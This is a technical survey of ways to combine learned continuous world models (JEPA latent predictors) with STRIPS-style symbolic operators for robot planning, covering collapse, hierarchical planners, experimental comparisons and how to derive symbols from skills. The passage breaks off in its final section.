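# Combining learned continuous world models with symbolic operators: who does what, and how hybrids are built

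## Continuous world models and symbolic operators

In current AI research, a world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes when an agent acts. An agent can use it to test an action before taking it. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) divides such models by what they predict. Some predict the next camera image, and so may have to account for shadows, textures and sensor noise that make no difference to the task. Others first reduce the image to a compact state and predict how that state changes. The state can be a vector of unnamed numbers, which suits neural networks, or a list of facts such as "block A is on block B", which suits a kind of planning program that dates back to about 1970. The two forms have complementary strengths, and researchers have built several hybrids that use both.

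A small example shows how the two kinds of model work. Three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table under a gripper that can hold one block at a time, and a camera records the scene. C sits on top of A, and B stands by itself. The task is to put A on B. A person sees at once that C has to come off first. The two kinds of model arrive at this step in very different ways, if at all.

### Predicting with vectors

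The continuous models that matter most here follow the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA has two parts. The encoder, E, is a network that turns an observation oₜ (the camera image at time t) into a vector of numbers, the latent state. The predictor, P, takes that latent state and an action aₜ and computes the next latent state. Training needs only recordings of images and the actions taken between them, with no labels for blocks or positions. In nearly the notation of *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), training minimises this quantity, averaged over the recorded transitions:

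L = ‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

The first term is the squared error between the latent state the predictor computed and the one the encoder produces from the image that actually followed. R is a regulariser, an extra penalty on the encoder, and λ sets its weight.

Without R, training fails because the encoder can output the same vector for every image, whether C is on A, on the table or in the gripper. The predictor then only has to output that vector too, and the error is exactly zero. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts pixels cannot collapse this way because the camera fixes its target, whereas a JEPA computes its own target and can make it the same for every image.

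*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies for collapse: a slowly moving copy of the encoder that supplies the targets, a penalty on the variance and covariance of the latent numbers, and a penalty that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses the last of these. Its regulariser, SIGReg, projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions. Along each direction, every latent state becomes a single number, and a statistical test measures how far the distribution of those numbers is from a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder puts all the numbers at one point, which is very far from a bell curve, so the penalty is large. Checking single directions is enough in principle because, by the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution that matches the Gaussian along every direction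 matches it as a whole.

With λ set to 0.1, that one penalty replaces the six adjustable loss weights of the closest earlier model that learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels. The resulting model is small by current standards, with 15 million parameters, and can be trained on a single GPU in a few hours. It compresses a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, about 150,000 numbers, into a latent state of 192 numbers.

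Maes and colleagues tested what those 192 numbers encode by training simple read-out functions, called probes, on the finished latent states. On a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block around a plane, a linear probe recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.986 and its angle with 0.902. In a three-dimensional task with a robot arm and a cube, the cube's orientation was hard to recover, both for this model and for its rivals. The vector therefore contains most of the information about where things are, but that information is spread across it, and extracting it takes a probe trained on the true positions.

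### Planning by sampling

To plan with such a model, an agent needs an image of the goal, here A standing on B. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latent states. The planner then uses the cross-entropy method. It draws action sequences at random, runs each one through the predictor step by step, and measures the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the goal's latent state. It keeps the sequences that end nearest to the goal, shifts its random draws towards them, and repeats. Maes and colleagues draw 300 sequences per round, keep the best 30, and run 10 rounds on most of their tasks, for a total of 3,000 sequences per plan. Planning still takes under a second. The robot carries out the plan, takes a new image and replans.

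The planner looks only five predictions ahead, and each prediction covers five time steps, so its horizon is 25 time steps. Planning further ahead is difficult because the predictor works from its own earlier output, so errors accumulate. In the cube task, each goal came from 25 time steps later in the same recording, so no goal lay beyond one horizon. There was also only one cube, so the planner never had to clear away a block like C. Even so, LeWorldModel performed slightly worse than DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image encoder. Maes and colleagues list short horizons among their method's limitations.

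Even when collapse is prevented, so that different images generally get different latent states, a small latent distance to the goal does not guarantee that the task is nearly done. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, found that a probe can read a task-relevant quantity accurately from the latent state even when that quantity barely affects the distances the planner uses. When they trained latent distances to correlate with distances between the true task states, planning succeeded more often than with LeWorldModel. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* gives an example in which LeWorldModel and two other anti-collapse methods all mix tipped cups with upright ones. In the block scene, the gripper holding C a centimetre above A may look almost the same to a camera as C resting on A, but the two situations require different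 next actions.

### Facts and operators

The standard form of symbolic planning comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described it as searching through "world models", by which they meant sets of logical formulas. The phrase has since changed its meaning, and such a set is now called a symbolic state.

A predicate is a statement about objects that is true or false in a given state. Five are enough for the block scene: on(x, y), ontable(x), clear(x) for a block with nothing on top of it, holding(x), and handempty. The symbolic state is the set of truth values of all of them at one moment, and by convention one writes down only the true ones. The starting state is

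{on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C), handempty}

An operator describes an action by what must be true before it and what it changes. Fikes and Nilsson wrote the changes as a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. The block scene needs four operators.

| Operator | Preconditions | Add | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |
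| pick-up(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |

The same four operators appear in *Online Action Recognition* (2020), in a slightly wordier form. There are two operators for lifting a block because a STRIPS operator makes the same changes wherever it applies. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (2011) drops ontable(x) from the preconditions of pick-up, so that it covers any clear block. Whether another block becomes clear then depends on what the lifted block was standing on, so fixed lists can no longer express the effect.

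Now apply unstack(C, A) to the starting state. Its three preconditions, on(C, A), clear(C) and handempty, are all in the set, so the operator is applicable. Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, give the rule for the next state in one line:

s′ = (s \ Del) ∪ Add

That is, take the old state, remove the deleted facts and put in the added ones. The result is

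{ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B), holding(C)}

The operator did not have to mention that block B stayed where it was, because Nilsson and Fikes assumed that whatever an operator does not name stays unchanged. This convention was the real novelty. An earlier planner by Cordell Green worked purely by logical proof. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain in *STRIPS*, an earlier technical note, that it needed special axioms for everything an action leaves alone. After each movement of the robot, it might have to prove again that some box was still in its place. The STRIPS convention, however, requires a very simple world. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson called the program "extremely limited" because it allowed only one action at a time, with instantaneous effects, and nothing else could change anything.

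### Chaining operators into a plan

A planner can chain operators by working back from the goal, which is roughly what STRIPS did. The goal is on(A, B). Only stack(A, B) adds that fact, and it requires holding(A) and clear(B). clear(B) is already true. To get holding(A) while A is on the table, the planner needs pick-up(A), which requires clear(A), but clear(A) is false because C is on A. unstack(C, A) makes clear(A) true but deletes handempty, which pick-up(A) also requires, so put-down(C) must come between them. The finished plan is unstack(C, A), put-down(C), pick-up(A), stack(A, B).

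The planner found that C was in the way by matching a missing precondition with an add list. No step used the distance between C and A or the appearance of the scene. The same matching works for longer plans, although the search can grow very large. Fikes and Nilsson report that the original program took 66 seconds on a task of pushing three boxes together, most of it spent proving theorems, and that all nine nodes the search generated lay on the path to the solution. Modern planners derive their search guidance automatically from the operators.

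The operators in the table are lifted, meaning that x and y are variables that can stand for any blocks. A propositional operator is written for particular named objects, such as unstack(C, A). Three blocks give 18 propositional operators and 16 separate facts, and ten blocks give 200 operators and 121 facts. The four lifted operators stay the same for any number of blocks, so operators learned in this form carry over unchanged to larger problems, as Reiter and colleagues point out.

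The propositional form has a use of its own, because it turns planning into arithmetic on bits. Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, write a symbolic state as a binary vector x, with one bit per fact, and each operator as a set of binary masks over those bits. Two masks pick out the bits that must be 1 and the bits that must be 0 before the action. The other two hold the effects:

x′ = add ∨ (x ∧ ¬del)

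This is the same add-and-delete rule, applied to each bit. A learning program can search for operators in this form because each one is a few zeros and ones. In the block scene, x has 16 bits and so 65,536 possible values, of which only 22 describe an arrangement the gripper can produce.

### Shakey

All of this assumes that someone or something supplies the facts. Fikes and Nilsson built STRIPS for Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI) worked on from 1966 to 1972. According to SRI's web page *Shakey the Robot*, it was the first mobile robot able to perceive and reason about its surroundings. It was therefore the first to divide the work between perception and symbolic planning.

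*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's technical reports, describes the robot as a system with five levels. The vehicle was at the bottom. The second level held simple commands such as ROLL and TILT, and the third held packaged behaviours such as PUSH, which researchers today would call skills. STRIPS, on the fourth level, arranged these behaviours into plans, and a program at the top carried the plans out. A few special vision routines at the lower levels located objects in the television picture. The shared model of the world consisted of logical statements, though many of them contained measurements, such as the robot's position in feet and its bearing in degrees.

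People had written every predicate, operator and vision routine by hand, and had simplified the robot's surroundings to suit. In the project's early environment, the objects were plain boxes and wedges in red, grey or white, on a floor without visible markings. Even so, the operators could fail to match what the robot could do or what happened when it acted. STRIPS found a plan for switching on a light by climbing onto a box, although the robot could neither climb boxes nor work switches, as Fikes and Nilsson remark in a footnote. The planner works only from descriptions of actions and cannot check whether they match anything real. When Shakey did carry out a plan, the outcome often differed from the predicted one. The project therefore added a monitor, which checked after each step whether the facts needed for the rest of the plan were true. It could then repeat a failed step, skip an unnecessary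 one or call for a new plan. However, it could not detect sensing errors, so if a vision routine wrongly reported clear(A), the monitor would treat it as true.

### Rounding a vector into a code

A learned encoder might produce symbols without that handwork. The simplest way is to round its outputs. If the encoder produces four numbers per image and each is rounded to the nearest of five levels, the rounded values form one of 625 discrete codes. Ajith and Chamzas use a method of this type, finite scalar quantization, inside a JEPA-style model. The encoder produces a code for the current image, and the predictor learns to predict the code of the next one. After training, each distinct code becomes a node in a graph, and each recorded action becomes an arrow from one node to another.

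A program can already plan on such a graph by looking for a path from the start node to the goal node. Yet Ajith and Chamzas write that it is "still not a symbolic planning model", and the block scene shows why. Say the starting image gets the code (2, 0, 4, 1), and the image after unstack(C, A) gets (2, 3, 4, 0). Two values and five facts changed, but nothing in the training ties the second value to C or to any single fact. It might depend on clear(A) and the gripper's position together, and a change in the light might shift it as well. The code as a whole is only a label for the state. The graph records that the action once led from one label to another, but not why, so it gives no help in a state that the recordings never visited.

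A predicate must also have its own truth value, which can stay fixed while other facts change, and must stand for the same condition in every state, so that one operator can test and change it in any of them. To be used in lifted operators, it needs places for objects. A code for the whole image has none, so if a fourth block is put on the table, the old codes have no slot for it. Even a bit that follows the add-and-delete rule perfectly still needs grounding, a link that makes its truth depend on what the camera observes. How a symbol gets this link is an old question known as the symbol grounding problem.

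## Deciding what to learn as continuous and what to make symbolic

Linking symbols reliably to camera images takes a lot of work, so their benefit to a robot is open to question. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, a 2026 paper on event semantics, proposes that a JEPA learn what the states are and a separate program discover discrete operators that describe how they change. *Critiques of World Models* (2025) also proposes an architecture that mixes continuous and discrete representations at several levels, but in both papers the combination is only a proposal.

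The usual reasons for combining learned continuous models with symbolic operators are that appearances vary too much for handwritten rules, that errors build up over long chains of small predictions, that operators can be recombined to reach new goals, and that people can read and change a symbolic goal. Some of these reasons have much better evidence than others. The buildup of errors is a reason to predict in longer steps, whether or not those steps are symbolic.

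### Perception

William Benzon gives the example of a chair in *My main response to LeCun's position paper* (2022), a reply to Yann LeCun, who proposed the JEPA. People use so many different objects as chairs that no physical description covers them all. The objects share a role in the act of sitting. A rule for clear(A) written in terms of pixels has a milder form of the same problem, because it would have to allow for every kind of lighting, every camera angle and every gripper position that hides the top of the block. Shakey's builders avoided most of this problem by using plain boxes on an unmarked floor.

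In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), an essay in the magazine Noema, LeCun and Jacob Browning argue that a neural network can learn from examples because it is a continuous function, which training can improve a little at a time. They add that this continuity causes trouble when a task involves strict rules and discrete symbols.

Learned perception works well when the network has good training targets. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* trained a network to estimate the positions of six simulated blocks, each 4 cm wide, from three fixed cameras, with an error of about 3 mm. In 90% of scenes, all the facts derived from the estimates, such as which block rested on which, were correct. When a planner with symbolic actions used these estimates instead of the true positions, its success rate on tasks of one to six skills fell by an average of one percentage point.

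That network learned from recorded block positions. A JEPA has no such targets, and its training objective can lead the encoder to keep the wrong information. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained one on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings in which the room, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. The background was easier to predict than the arm, so the encoder kept the identity of the scene and discarded the arm. Plans made with it scored zero, the same as leaving the arm still. They fixed this by also training the model to predict the action from the states before and after it (inverse dynamics), which requires the encoder to keep whatever the action changes. The case for learning perception is strong, but predicting the next latent state does not by itself separate relevant from irrelevant variation.

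### The error calculation

The argument about errors comes with some simple arithmetic. In the Delft experiments, moving one block takes 38 steps when the planner chooses individual positions for the robot's hand. Suppose that each step goes right 99% of the time. The chance that all the steps go right is then

one skill: 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68

six skills: 0.99²²⁸ ≈ 0.10

If the planner treats a whole skill as one step, and each skill succeeds 98% of the time, the chance for six skills is

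0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89

The 98% is the measured rate at which the trained robot policy performed the skill its label named. The 99% only illustrates a success rate for single steps, and it is lower than the roughly 99.95% needed to match 98% per skill.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that each has the same chance of failing, and that one failure makes the whole task fail. LeCun (2024) used the same formula, written as (1 − e)ⁿ, in lecture slides at Harvard to argue that language models that generate one token at a time are "doomed". The formula doesn't apply to a language model that notices and corrects its mistakes, or to a robot that takes a new picture after each action and plans again.

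Independence is also a poor description of how robots fail. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports testing a planner five times on each of 27 pairs of start and goal. For each pair, either all five attempts succeeded or all five failed, so success depended almost entirely on the task rather than on chance.

Nor is a prediction simply right or wrong. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, use a bound that treats the error as a distance. Let eₕ be the distance between the predicted and true latent states after h predictions, ε the most that a single prediction can add, and L the most by which the predictor can stretch the distance between two inputs. Then

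eₕ₊₁ ≤ L·eₕ + ε

and, starting from no error,

eₕ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹)

After 38 predictions, the bound is 38ε if L is exactly 1, about 364ε if L is 1.1, and less than 10ε if L is 0.9. These are worst cases, but they show that the error can depend heavily on L as well as on the number of steps. If the predictor tends to shrink differences, earlier errors shrink too, and a long chain of predictions may accumulate little error.

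The part of the argument that still holds is a reason to plan with fewer, longer steps, but not a reason to give those steps symbolic names. A planner could choose each skill by picking a vector and get the same benefit from taking fewer steps.

### New goals and readable goals

The four block operators work for any arrangement of any number of blocks, so a planner can chain them to reach goals that nobody had in mind when writing them. Continuous world models share part of this advantage, because an agent that can predict the effects of its actions can pursue any goal for which it has a picture. The planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* was trained on recordings from 25 maze layouts and then navigated 20 layouts it had never encountered.

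Matching preconditions also leads a symbolic planner to unstack(C, A) even if removing C makes the scene look less like the goal. Benzon describes a more general version of this idea, in which a search is stuck short of the goal at a point where every small change makes things worse. If that point has a name, the search can jump to another point whose name is close to it. Names provide an ordering that does not depend on the slope of the objective function. The example is hypothetical, and Benzon has no experiment to support it, but getting stuck in this way is a large part of the trouble with latent planners.

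A symbolic goal can also leave parts of the state unspecified. The goal on(A, B) does not specify where C ends up. A goal image fixes the positions of C, the arm and everything else in view, and a planner that measures distance in latent space may spend effort matching all of it. Zhang and colleagues point to this problem in a maze, where a walking robot has to reach a place and the exact pose of its legs is irrelevant. They list goals stated in words as future work.

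Constraints are similar. In the Delft block scene, a tower may hold at most four blocks. To lower the limit to three, a person edits one precondition. In a purely latent planner, someone would have to write or train a function that detects a tower's height from the latent state and penalizes towers above the limit. Symbols seem to have a clear advantage here, but this conclusion rests on reasoning alone. Even the Delft planner with symbolic actions receives its goal as an observation of the finished scene, so the experiments do not measure how much readable goals help.

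### LeCun's alternative

There is a serious case for using no symbols at all. In 2015 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton ended an article in Nature with a call to replace the "rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors", as Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* recounts. LeCun (2022) proposed a complete architecture along these lines, in which every module is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in any input would change the output.

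Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, summarise how it would work. A perception module estimates the current state, an actor module proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts where those actions lead. A cost module turns the prediction into a single number, C. Part of this cost is fixed and stands for basic needs such as avoiding pain. Another part learns to predict future costs. The agent then adjusts its proposed actions a to lower C, which in the simplest case means repeating

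a ← a − η ∂C/∂a

where η sets the size of each adjustment. Planning becomes a matter of rolling downhill. Meta AI, LeCun's employer at the time, quotes him as intending the same gradient to serve for "planning, reasoning, or learning".

Logic does not fit this scheme. A fact such as clear(A) is either true or false, with no slope between the two for the procedure to follow. Dawid and LeCun say in a footnote that logical reasoning is hard to combine with deep learning because it is not differentiable. LeCun does not deny that people use symbols. In a passage that Benzon quotes, he and Browning describe the empiricist view of symbols as a useful invention for communication that grew out of more general learning abilities.

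This position is attractive because nobody has to choose a vocabulary. Handwritten operators can be wrong about the world, as when STRIPS planned for Shakey to climb onto a box. A fixed list of predicates also loses any information the predicates don't express, and a planner that uses only the list cannot recover it. In a fully differentiable system, training on an error in the final result can in principle correct every part that contributed to it, including the representation.

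LeCun proposes handling long tasks with a stack of JEPAs. The lowest one predicts a short way ahead in detail. Each higher one predicts further ahead from a less detailed representation, because precise information about the present is of little use for predicting the distant future and may even make those predictions worse. An agent would plan at the top level and pass the plan's intermediate states down as targets for the level below.

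In 2022 this was a proposed design, but researchers have since built parts of it. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot planner that works much like LeWorldModel's. The planner treats the latent distance to the goal as an energy and minimises it with the cross-entropy method rather than by following gradients. It is a working example of reasoning as optimisation, although at a single level and over short distances.

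### Longer steps without symbols

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* adds a second level with HWM, a system whose two predictors share a latent space. The low-level predictor, F₁, computes the effect of individual actions. The high-level predictor, F₂, predicts the next waypoint from the current one and a macro-action, a short vector into which a learned encoder compresses all the actions between the two waypoints. For the real robot arm, this vector has four numbers, and F₂ learns from recorded segments of up to four seconds.

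Planning runs from the top down. The high-level planner looks for macro-actions l₁ to l_H that bring the predicted state close to the goal state z_g:

minimise ‖z_g − F₂(l₁, …, l_H; z₁)‖₁

The first state along the predicted route, z̃₁, becomes the subgoal. The low-level planner then looks for actions that reach it:

minimise ‖z̃₁ − F₁(a₁, …, aₕ; z₁)‖₁

The robot acts, takes a new image, and both levels plan again. Neither level has labels, rewards or predicates. The robot's models learned from about 130 hours of unlabelled recordings.

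| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, pick and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot arm, pick and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Robot arm, open and close drawers | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Unseen maze, distance 5–8 | 100% | 100% |
| Unseen maze, distance 9–12 | 84% | 95% |
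| Unseen maze, distance 13–16 | 44% | 83% |

HWM's gains grow with distance, and they do not come from having a larger model. On Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, a single-level model with slightly more parameters than HWM reached only 15% success at 75 steps. Compressing actions also matters. When the high-level planner had to choose every individual action between waypoints instead of a macro-action, success on the longest maze routes (distance 13–16) fell from 83% to 37%.

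Part of the improvement comes from lower prediction error. The low-level predictor needs up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead, while the high-level one needs only one. The low-level predictor was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the high-level one from about one and a half seconds.

The single-level robot planner, however, scored 0% because it only moved the arm closer to the goal, and picking something up often requires moving the arm away from where it will finish. Accumulated prediction error was not the cause. When people gave the same planner a picture of the moment of grasping as an intermediate goal, it succeeded 80% of the time with both the cup and the box, using the same world model. HWM found usable subgoals by itself and so recovered most of that 80%.

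When each macro-action had more than four numbers, HWM's high-level planner tended to propose subgoals that the low-level planner could not reach. The remedy was to make the macro-actions less expressive. A symbolic planner would handle this with preconditions, but HWM has no equivalent.

The shared latent space is another limitation, and *H-JEPA* removes it by giving each level its own encoder. Its best result is in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. A three-level model succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 18% for a single-level model, and used less computation. The higher levels kept the robot's position and lost the pose of its legs, although nobody specified this.

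Zhang and colleagues also separated the effects of longer steps and more abstract states. When all three levels had to share one latent space, the success rate was a little over half that of the full system. When a single-level planner used the three-level model only to measure its distance to the goal, the success rate was at most 22%. Most of the gain therefore depended on combining longer steps with more abstract states.

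However, this kind of abstraction appeared only where some parts of the scene changed at least twice as fast as others, as legs do compared with the position of the body. In the manipulation tasks, the difference was smaller and the higher levels discarded little. A block in a gripper moves about as fast as the gripper, so a stack of JEPAs may not learn anything like on(C, A).

Other groups have found different ways to improve long-range planning without symbols:

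- Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Step*, train a single predictor to jump any number of steps ahead, starting with short jumps and gradually adding longer ones. They report an average improvement of 13% over LeWorldModel.
- Zhao and colleagues use separate latent spaces for route planning and for precise movement. On five tasks with goals 100 steps away, their model averaged 69.5% against 38.6% for LeWorldModel. It reached 52% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and 41% on Push-T.
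- Du, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Prediction*, do away with the search. Their network proposes an action directly from the current state and the goal, and the predictor supplies the next state for the next proposal. It averaged 86.8% over four tasks, and on the farthest Push-T goals it reached 42%, where LeWorldModel reached 12%.

These averages need some care because random actions succeeded on 40% of the farthest goals in the last study's cube task. The goals come from later moments in the same recordings, and the cube has probably hardly moved in many of them. The Delft group tested LeWorldModel and DINO-WM on moves of 7.5 to 43 cm in the same cube environment. Neither succeeded more than 12% of the time at the shortest distance, and both failed at every longer one.

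Even so, longer steps are a good answer to the error argument against continuous models, because they help a great deal and do not require symbols. These experiments do not show whether symbols would help further once the steps are equally long.

### Four kinds of action, compared

The Delft study addresses this with a simulated robot arm that rearranges six blocks on a table with two areas of six places each. The arm can move a block to a free place, stack it on another block, take it off a stack, or wait. The tasks need sequences of 1 to 14 skills, with 100 tasks at each length, and the study tests every version of the planner on all 1,400.

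In every version, one step of the world model covers one complete skill. A network called a flow policy turns the current scene and some random noise, the seed, into 256 motor commands. Different seeds can give different movements, and the policy can also receive a code or label specifying what to do. The planner uses a JEPA world model to compare sequences of skills by their latent distance to the goal, and replans after each skill. The versions differ in how the planner specifies a skill and how it decides which skills to consider, while the policy architecture, the world model's training recipe and the planning framework stay the same.

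- With a **compressed seed**, the planner chooses a short learned summary of the noise. Nobody tells the system what the skills are.
- A **learned code** is one of 625 discrete codes. A network learns them by comparing the scene before and after each demonstrated skill.
- An **object-centric code** also comes from such comparisons, but it has a fixed form: which block moves, what it ends up on, and roughly where. It requires observations that list the objects separately.
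- A **symbolic label** names the skill, the block and the target. People label every demonstration and write the preconditions and effects by hand.

All four need people or a script to divide the demonstrations into complete skills. The study also includes a motor-level planner, which has the same kind of world model but chooses one hand position at a time.

| Action | One skill | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
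| Hand position (motor level) | 1% | 0% |
| Compressed seed | 8% | 0% |
| Learned code | 79% | falls to 5% at six skills |
| Object-centric code | 92% | half to three quarters of the label's success at two to five skills |
| Symbolic label | 93–96% | 93–96% up to six skills, then falls |

At 99% success per motor-level step, a 38-step skill should succeed 68% of the time, but it succeeded only 1% of the time. The planner completed 9% of moves under 10 cm and none of the longer ones. A longer horizon and a larger planning budget made no difference. Small errors adding up over many steps therefore don't fully explain the failure. Distance to the goal probably gives the planner too little guidance, as with the robot arm that could not pick up a cup.

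With the symbolic label, the planner did slightly better than calculated. Six skills at 98% each give 89%, but the planner reached at least 93%. This is probably because each task allowed five more skills than the minimum, so the robot could try again after a mistake, while the calculation assumes independence and doesn't account for retries.

A long step helps only if the planner can reliably select a particular outcome. The compressed seed fails even though it covers a whole skill, as the label does. A fresh random seed produced some valid skill 57% of the time, but after compression this fell to 30%, and stacking and unstacking became rare. The ordinary learned code has a related weakness because it describes a change relative to the scene in which the network learned it, so the same code may do something else in another scene. The object-centric code keeps its meaning across scenes, which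 is one property that makes a distinction useful as a symbol, and it keeps working longer as the tasks grow.

### What the symbols contributed

The label has two possible advantages. It names the skill clearly, and it comes with handwritten rules that the planner uses to determine which skills are possible in each scene. To separate these advantages, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues removed only the rules. The planner could then consider any label whose block and target existed, even if another block was on top of the one to be moved, and it could no longer use the effects given in the rules to keep track of the scene.

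Removing the label's preconditions and effects lowered success by 10 to 47 percentage points, depending on the length of the task. The object-centric code has a learned substitute for these rules, a classifier that estimates whether a code will work in a given state, and removing it lowered success by only 2 to 13 points. With both removed, the label and the object-centric code performed almost equally well. Most of the label's advantage on short tasks therefore came from its preconditions and effects, and little from its name.

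This is the best evidence in the comparison for symbolic operators, as opposed to symbolic names. It also shows a weakness of the learned system, whose classifier was only moderately good at judging from the latent state whether a skill was possible. Given one workable and one unworkable code chosen at random, it ranked them correctly 78% of the time. The handwritten rules were exactly right because the same people had designed the scene and its rules, but nobody could count on handwritten rules being exactly right for a cluttered kitchen table.

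The planner also needed the world model to choose among the valid labels. When it picked among them at random, it solved none of the tasks, even those that needed a single skill. Labels also helped the world model identify skills. On new transitions, it ranked the skill that had actually occurred first in 98% of cases with labels and about 60% with learned codes, even though the label model was trained on 51,000 transitions and each learned-code model on 128,000.

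The 0% result shows only that the planner needs some way of choosing among valid skills, and a learned world model is one way. The experiment did not try replacing the world model with an ordinary symbolic planner, which can also predict each skill's effects and work out which skills lead to the goal.

### Why the longest tasks fail

Every version gets worse from seven skills onwards, and all of them are close to zero beyond twelve. This is mainly because the planner seldom found a good plan, even though the world model's predictions could distinguish one from random sequences. For one task of 14 skills, the researchers gave the model an optimal plan and measured the predicted distance to the goal at the end. The result was between 7 and 20, compared with about 300 for random sequences.

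The planner uses beam search. It builds many sequences one skill at a time and after each addition keeps the 32 whose predicted states are closest to the goal. This can fail when a correct plan has to move away from the goal first. In the three-block scene, C starts on A. Suppose the goal is now to have C on A and A on B. The gripper can lift only one block, so C has to come off A first and go back at the end. Removing C undoes a part of the goal that was already met, so the scene may move further from the goal. With three blocks, the search can still find the plan, but with six blocks and a dozen moves, it may discard every sequence that begins correctly. Keeping 256 sequences instead of 32 did not help.

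There are exceptions, such as a 14-skill task that swaps the blocks of two towers, where the planner with symbolic labels succeeded in 87% of trials. In one run the robot needed 16 skills because it had to correct two placements. From the fourth skill on, the preparatory moves in this layout reduce the distance, which is early enough for the search to keep them. The length of a task therefore matters less than whether progress is visible along the way.

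This is the same failure that kept the single-level robot planner from picking up a cup, but it occurs here at the level of whole skills. Symbols did not prevent it because they determined only which skills the planner could consider, while the latent distance still determined which sequences it kept. Such a planner is therefore not a fair test of Benzon's argument that names let a search escape from a dead end.

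The researchers had already solved all 1,400 tasks symbolically. To find 100 tasks at each length, they ran an exact search over the symbolic states, using the handwritten preconditions and effects, which gave the minimum number of skills for each task. The search was given complete and correct facts and did not have to move any blocks. Still, it suggests using symbols to find the sequence of skills and continuous models to work out and check the movements, which is the idea behind bilevel planning.

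## Choosing which distinctions deserve a symbol

A symbolic search can only use the facts in its vocabulary. The block scene's five predicates are traditional, and nothing in the camera image dictates that choice. A programmer could just as well record whether a block is red or whether it stands to the left of the gripper. Every extra predicate needs a test that works on real observations, and every extra fact doubles the number of conceivable symbolic states. Leaving out a predicate can be worse, because without clear(x) a planner will try to lift A from under C.

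A designer can derive the symbols from the robot's skills, choose symbols that reduce planning time, or choose symbols that make the remaining continuous problem easy. These criteria can lead to different sets of symbols for the same robot.

### Symbols for starting and finishing skills

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) ask what a robot must know to put the skills it already has in order. In their example, a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock. It has skills for approaching the key, approaching the lock, picking up the key and using it. Four facts are enough for planning: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether the lock is open. The same four facts are enough for a small grid, a large grid and a real robot with cameras and joints, because the skills handle everything else.

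A symbol, in their definition, is a name for a set of states, together with a test that returns true in exactly those states. Each skill o has a set I(o) of states in which the robot can start it, and the skill's precondition is the symbol that names this set. The robot also needs to know where a skill may lead. If it starts o somewhere in a set of states X, the image is the set of states in which it could end up:

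Im(X, o) = {s′ : P(s′ | s, o) > 0 for some s in X}

Here P(s′ | s, o) is the probability that o ends in s′ when it starts in s.

Now take a plan o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and a set Z₀ of possible starting states. The robot can be sure of starting o₁ if all of Z₀ lies inside I(o₁). Afterwards it is somewhere in Z₁ = Im(Z₀, o₁), so it can be sure of starting o₂ if all of Z₁ lies inside I(o₂). The whole plan is certain to run if and only if

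Zᵢ ⊆ I(oᵢ₊₁) for every i from 0 to n − 1

Preconditions and images are therefore enough to check any plan. They are also necessary, because any other correct check must accept and reject the same plans, and so must express the same conditions on each pair of successive skills. A block's colour is part of these conditions only if some skill depends on it.

The symbols are proven necessary only for determining whether an arbitrary plan is certain to run. A robot that needs only a handful of plans could manage with fewer. The proof also does not cover how long it takes to find a plan.

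The method also assumes that skills have fairly regular results. If a skill sent every starting state to its own arbitrary end state, no short list of symbols could describe the image. Konidaris and colleagues therefore look for skills with more regular results. The simplest kind always ends in the same small region, wherever it starts, so a single effect symbol can replace the image. The robot can then draw a graph with an arrow from one skill to another whenever every possible end state of the first is a valid start for the second, and plan using only the graph.

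Few manipulation skills are that simple, since moving one block leaves the others where they were. For these the paper gives each skill a mask, which lists the state variables that the skill changes:

Im(X, o) = Effect(o) ∩ Project(X, mask(o))

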